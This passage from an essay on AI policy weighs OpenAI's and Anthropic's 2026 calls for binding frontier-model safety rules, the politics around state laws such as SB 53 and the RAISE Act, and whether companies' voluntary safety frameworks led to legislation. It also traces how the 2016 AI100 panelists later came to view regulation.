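OpenAI eventually turned the idea into a strategy. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane called it "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt similar rules that would become the basis of a national standard. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on the states' laws and strengthen the federal office that tests frontier models.

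In his September post, Lehane went further and asked Congress to act before it adjourned and require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He wrote that AI-accelerated AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules". He wanted democratic standards to replace this "fragmented system of private governance". OpenAI would also work with other laboratories on industry standards, but as an addition to law, so the company rejected the idea that self-regulation could make AI safety law unnecessary.

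Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked OpenAI's call to that year's incidents, but the incidents probably only strengthened a change already under way.

Anthropic had already asked for stricter regulation. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft, as Musk had in 2017.

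In September, Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies made these new voluntary promises in the same month that one of them told Congress such promises were not enough. The two positions are consistent because a company can act at once, while a law takes years.

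Some people doubt the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

The suspicion is reasonable, but Lehane wanted the federal rules to cover only the few well-funded frontier labs, not start-ups. Such rules would mainly hurt a rival that was catching up with OpenAI and had spent less on safety, which is also the kind of company a safety law should cover.

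The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* said that OpenAI's list resembled the system that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". That description is a little unfair, since the EU's delay did not cover the rules for the most powerful models.

Political spending is another reason to be cautious about what companies say. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own funds to support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

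In September 2026 Lehane listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported, though a company risks little by praising a law that has already passed. Leading the Future had made the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to the group personally, and OpenAI does not control how he spends his own money. But a legislator considering a similar bill might reasonably pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's blog.

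### Did promises lead to laws, or laws to promises?

Self-regulation may have helped bring about the laws by supplying their content. AI100 observed in 2021 that many people saw work on better industry practice as a "precursor, or essential ingredient" of effective policy, and gave the Partnership on AI as an example. Terah Lyons, a member of the panel, had run the Partnership, so she had some reason to view it favorably.

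The record since then supports the idea, though the companies' safety frameworks contributed much more than the Partnership. SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the EU's code of practice draws on them. Another example is the "regulatory market", in which a government authorises private firms to do some of a regulator's work. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed it in a 2020 paper. AI100 repeated the proposal in 2021, Amodei offered it as an option in 2026, and California's SB 813 creates a voluntary version.

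Fear of a law may also have led companies to make promises. AI100 noted that some companies had appointed oversight boards for social media "to avoid stronger government oversight". The companies that signed the White House commitments as a stopgap evidently thought regulation was possible.

If fear of law produced the promises, they should have weakened as that fear faded. To some extent they did. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and that April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave the federal government's inaction as one reason. But competition was also growing and could have had the same effect. And several companies published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, just after the revocation, perhaps because of the Seoul deadline or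 because the EU's duties would begin that August.

Mistral does not fit a simple version of this theory. It is based in France and faced the AI Act more directly than most American developers, yet it published no framework by the Seoul deadline. A company that expects a law may instead wait to see exactly what the law requires.

Internal records could be the best evidence on this question. The threat of law probably mattered if executives discussed pending bills when they approved a framework, and probably mattered less if they mainly discussed test results. Drafts could show whether legislators copied a company's wording or the company copied theirs. Few of these records are public, but the lawsuits against OpenAI may make more of them public. Comparing developers that faced an imminent law with similar ones that did not would also help.

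Companies probably wrote their own safety rules partly to head off legislation, as experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest they might. Those rules probably then made legislation easier to write. Without them, California's legislators would have had to work out for themselves what a developer's safety plan should contain.

### What the forecasters of 2016 think now

In its notes on the 2016 AI100 report, the 2021 panel wrote that the two reports "agree in broad strokes", since both favoured smart regulation and opposed uninformed regulation. This is fair, because the 2016 panel had expected individual industries to need rules. But the 2021 panel wrote less about removing obstacles to AI and more about oversight. It counted at least 117 documents setting out AI principles between 2015 and 2020, mostly from companies, and thought company principles were of little use unless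 they fit with government oversight and enforcement.

Peter Stone, who led the 2016 panel, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause, and to set up regulators dedicated to AI. Stone told Wired that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not worried about human extinction. He thought people should learn how one model could be used and misused before companies raced to build the next.

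Eric Horvitz, the Partnership's first co-chair from Microsoft, defended regulation in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to the Guardian, he argued that guidance, regulation and reliability controls could help the field advance, and that having no regulation would "hold us back". The Financial Times had reported that lobbyists for Microsoft and other large companies were urging senators to pass the ban, so Horvitz's opinion is not a reliable guide to his employer's.

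The other co-chair, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that regulation was necessary but would not be enough. He proposed allowing only licensed developers to build the most sophisticated AI systems and requiring them to meet binding safety standards. This proposal is much stricter than anything California, New York or Illinois has enacted.

Oren Etzioni's position changed less. In a 2018 article for the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine, he answered "yes, and here's how" to whether governments should regulate AI, but he wanted them to regulate applications and leave research alone. His position is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the later rules for general-purpose models.

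Adam Thierer still prefers soft law. He moved to the R Street Institute, another market-oriented think tank, and in 2024 proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would stop states from regulating AI models. He argued that existing law already covers many harms, that conflicting state rules would burden small developers most, and that voluntary standards can change as fast as the technology.

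His best argument is that companies can revise their policies faster than governments can revise laws, and people who disagree with him accept part of it. AI100 warned that rules become inflexible once written into statute, and Amodei thinks a strict law passed in 2023 could have missed the main risks. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its AI law before enforcing it, while Anthropic could revise its safety policy every few weeks.

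But a company that can revise its rules quickly can also drop the ones that hinder it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Legislators can get some of the same flexibility by putting the duty in a statute and leaving the details to a code that experts update, roughly as the EU did for general-purpose models. Thierer's argument is therefore stronger against detailed statutes than against binding law in general.
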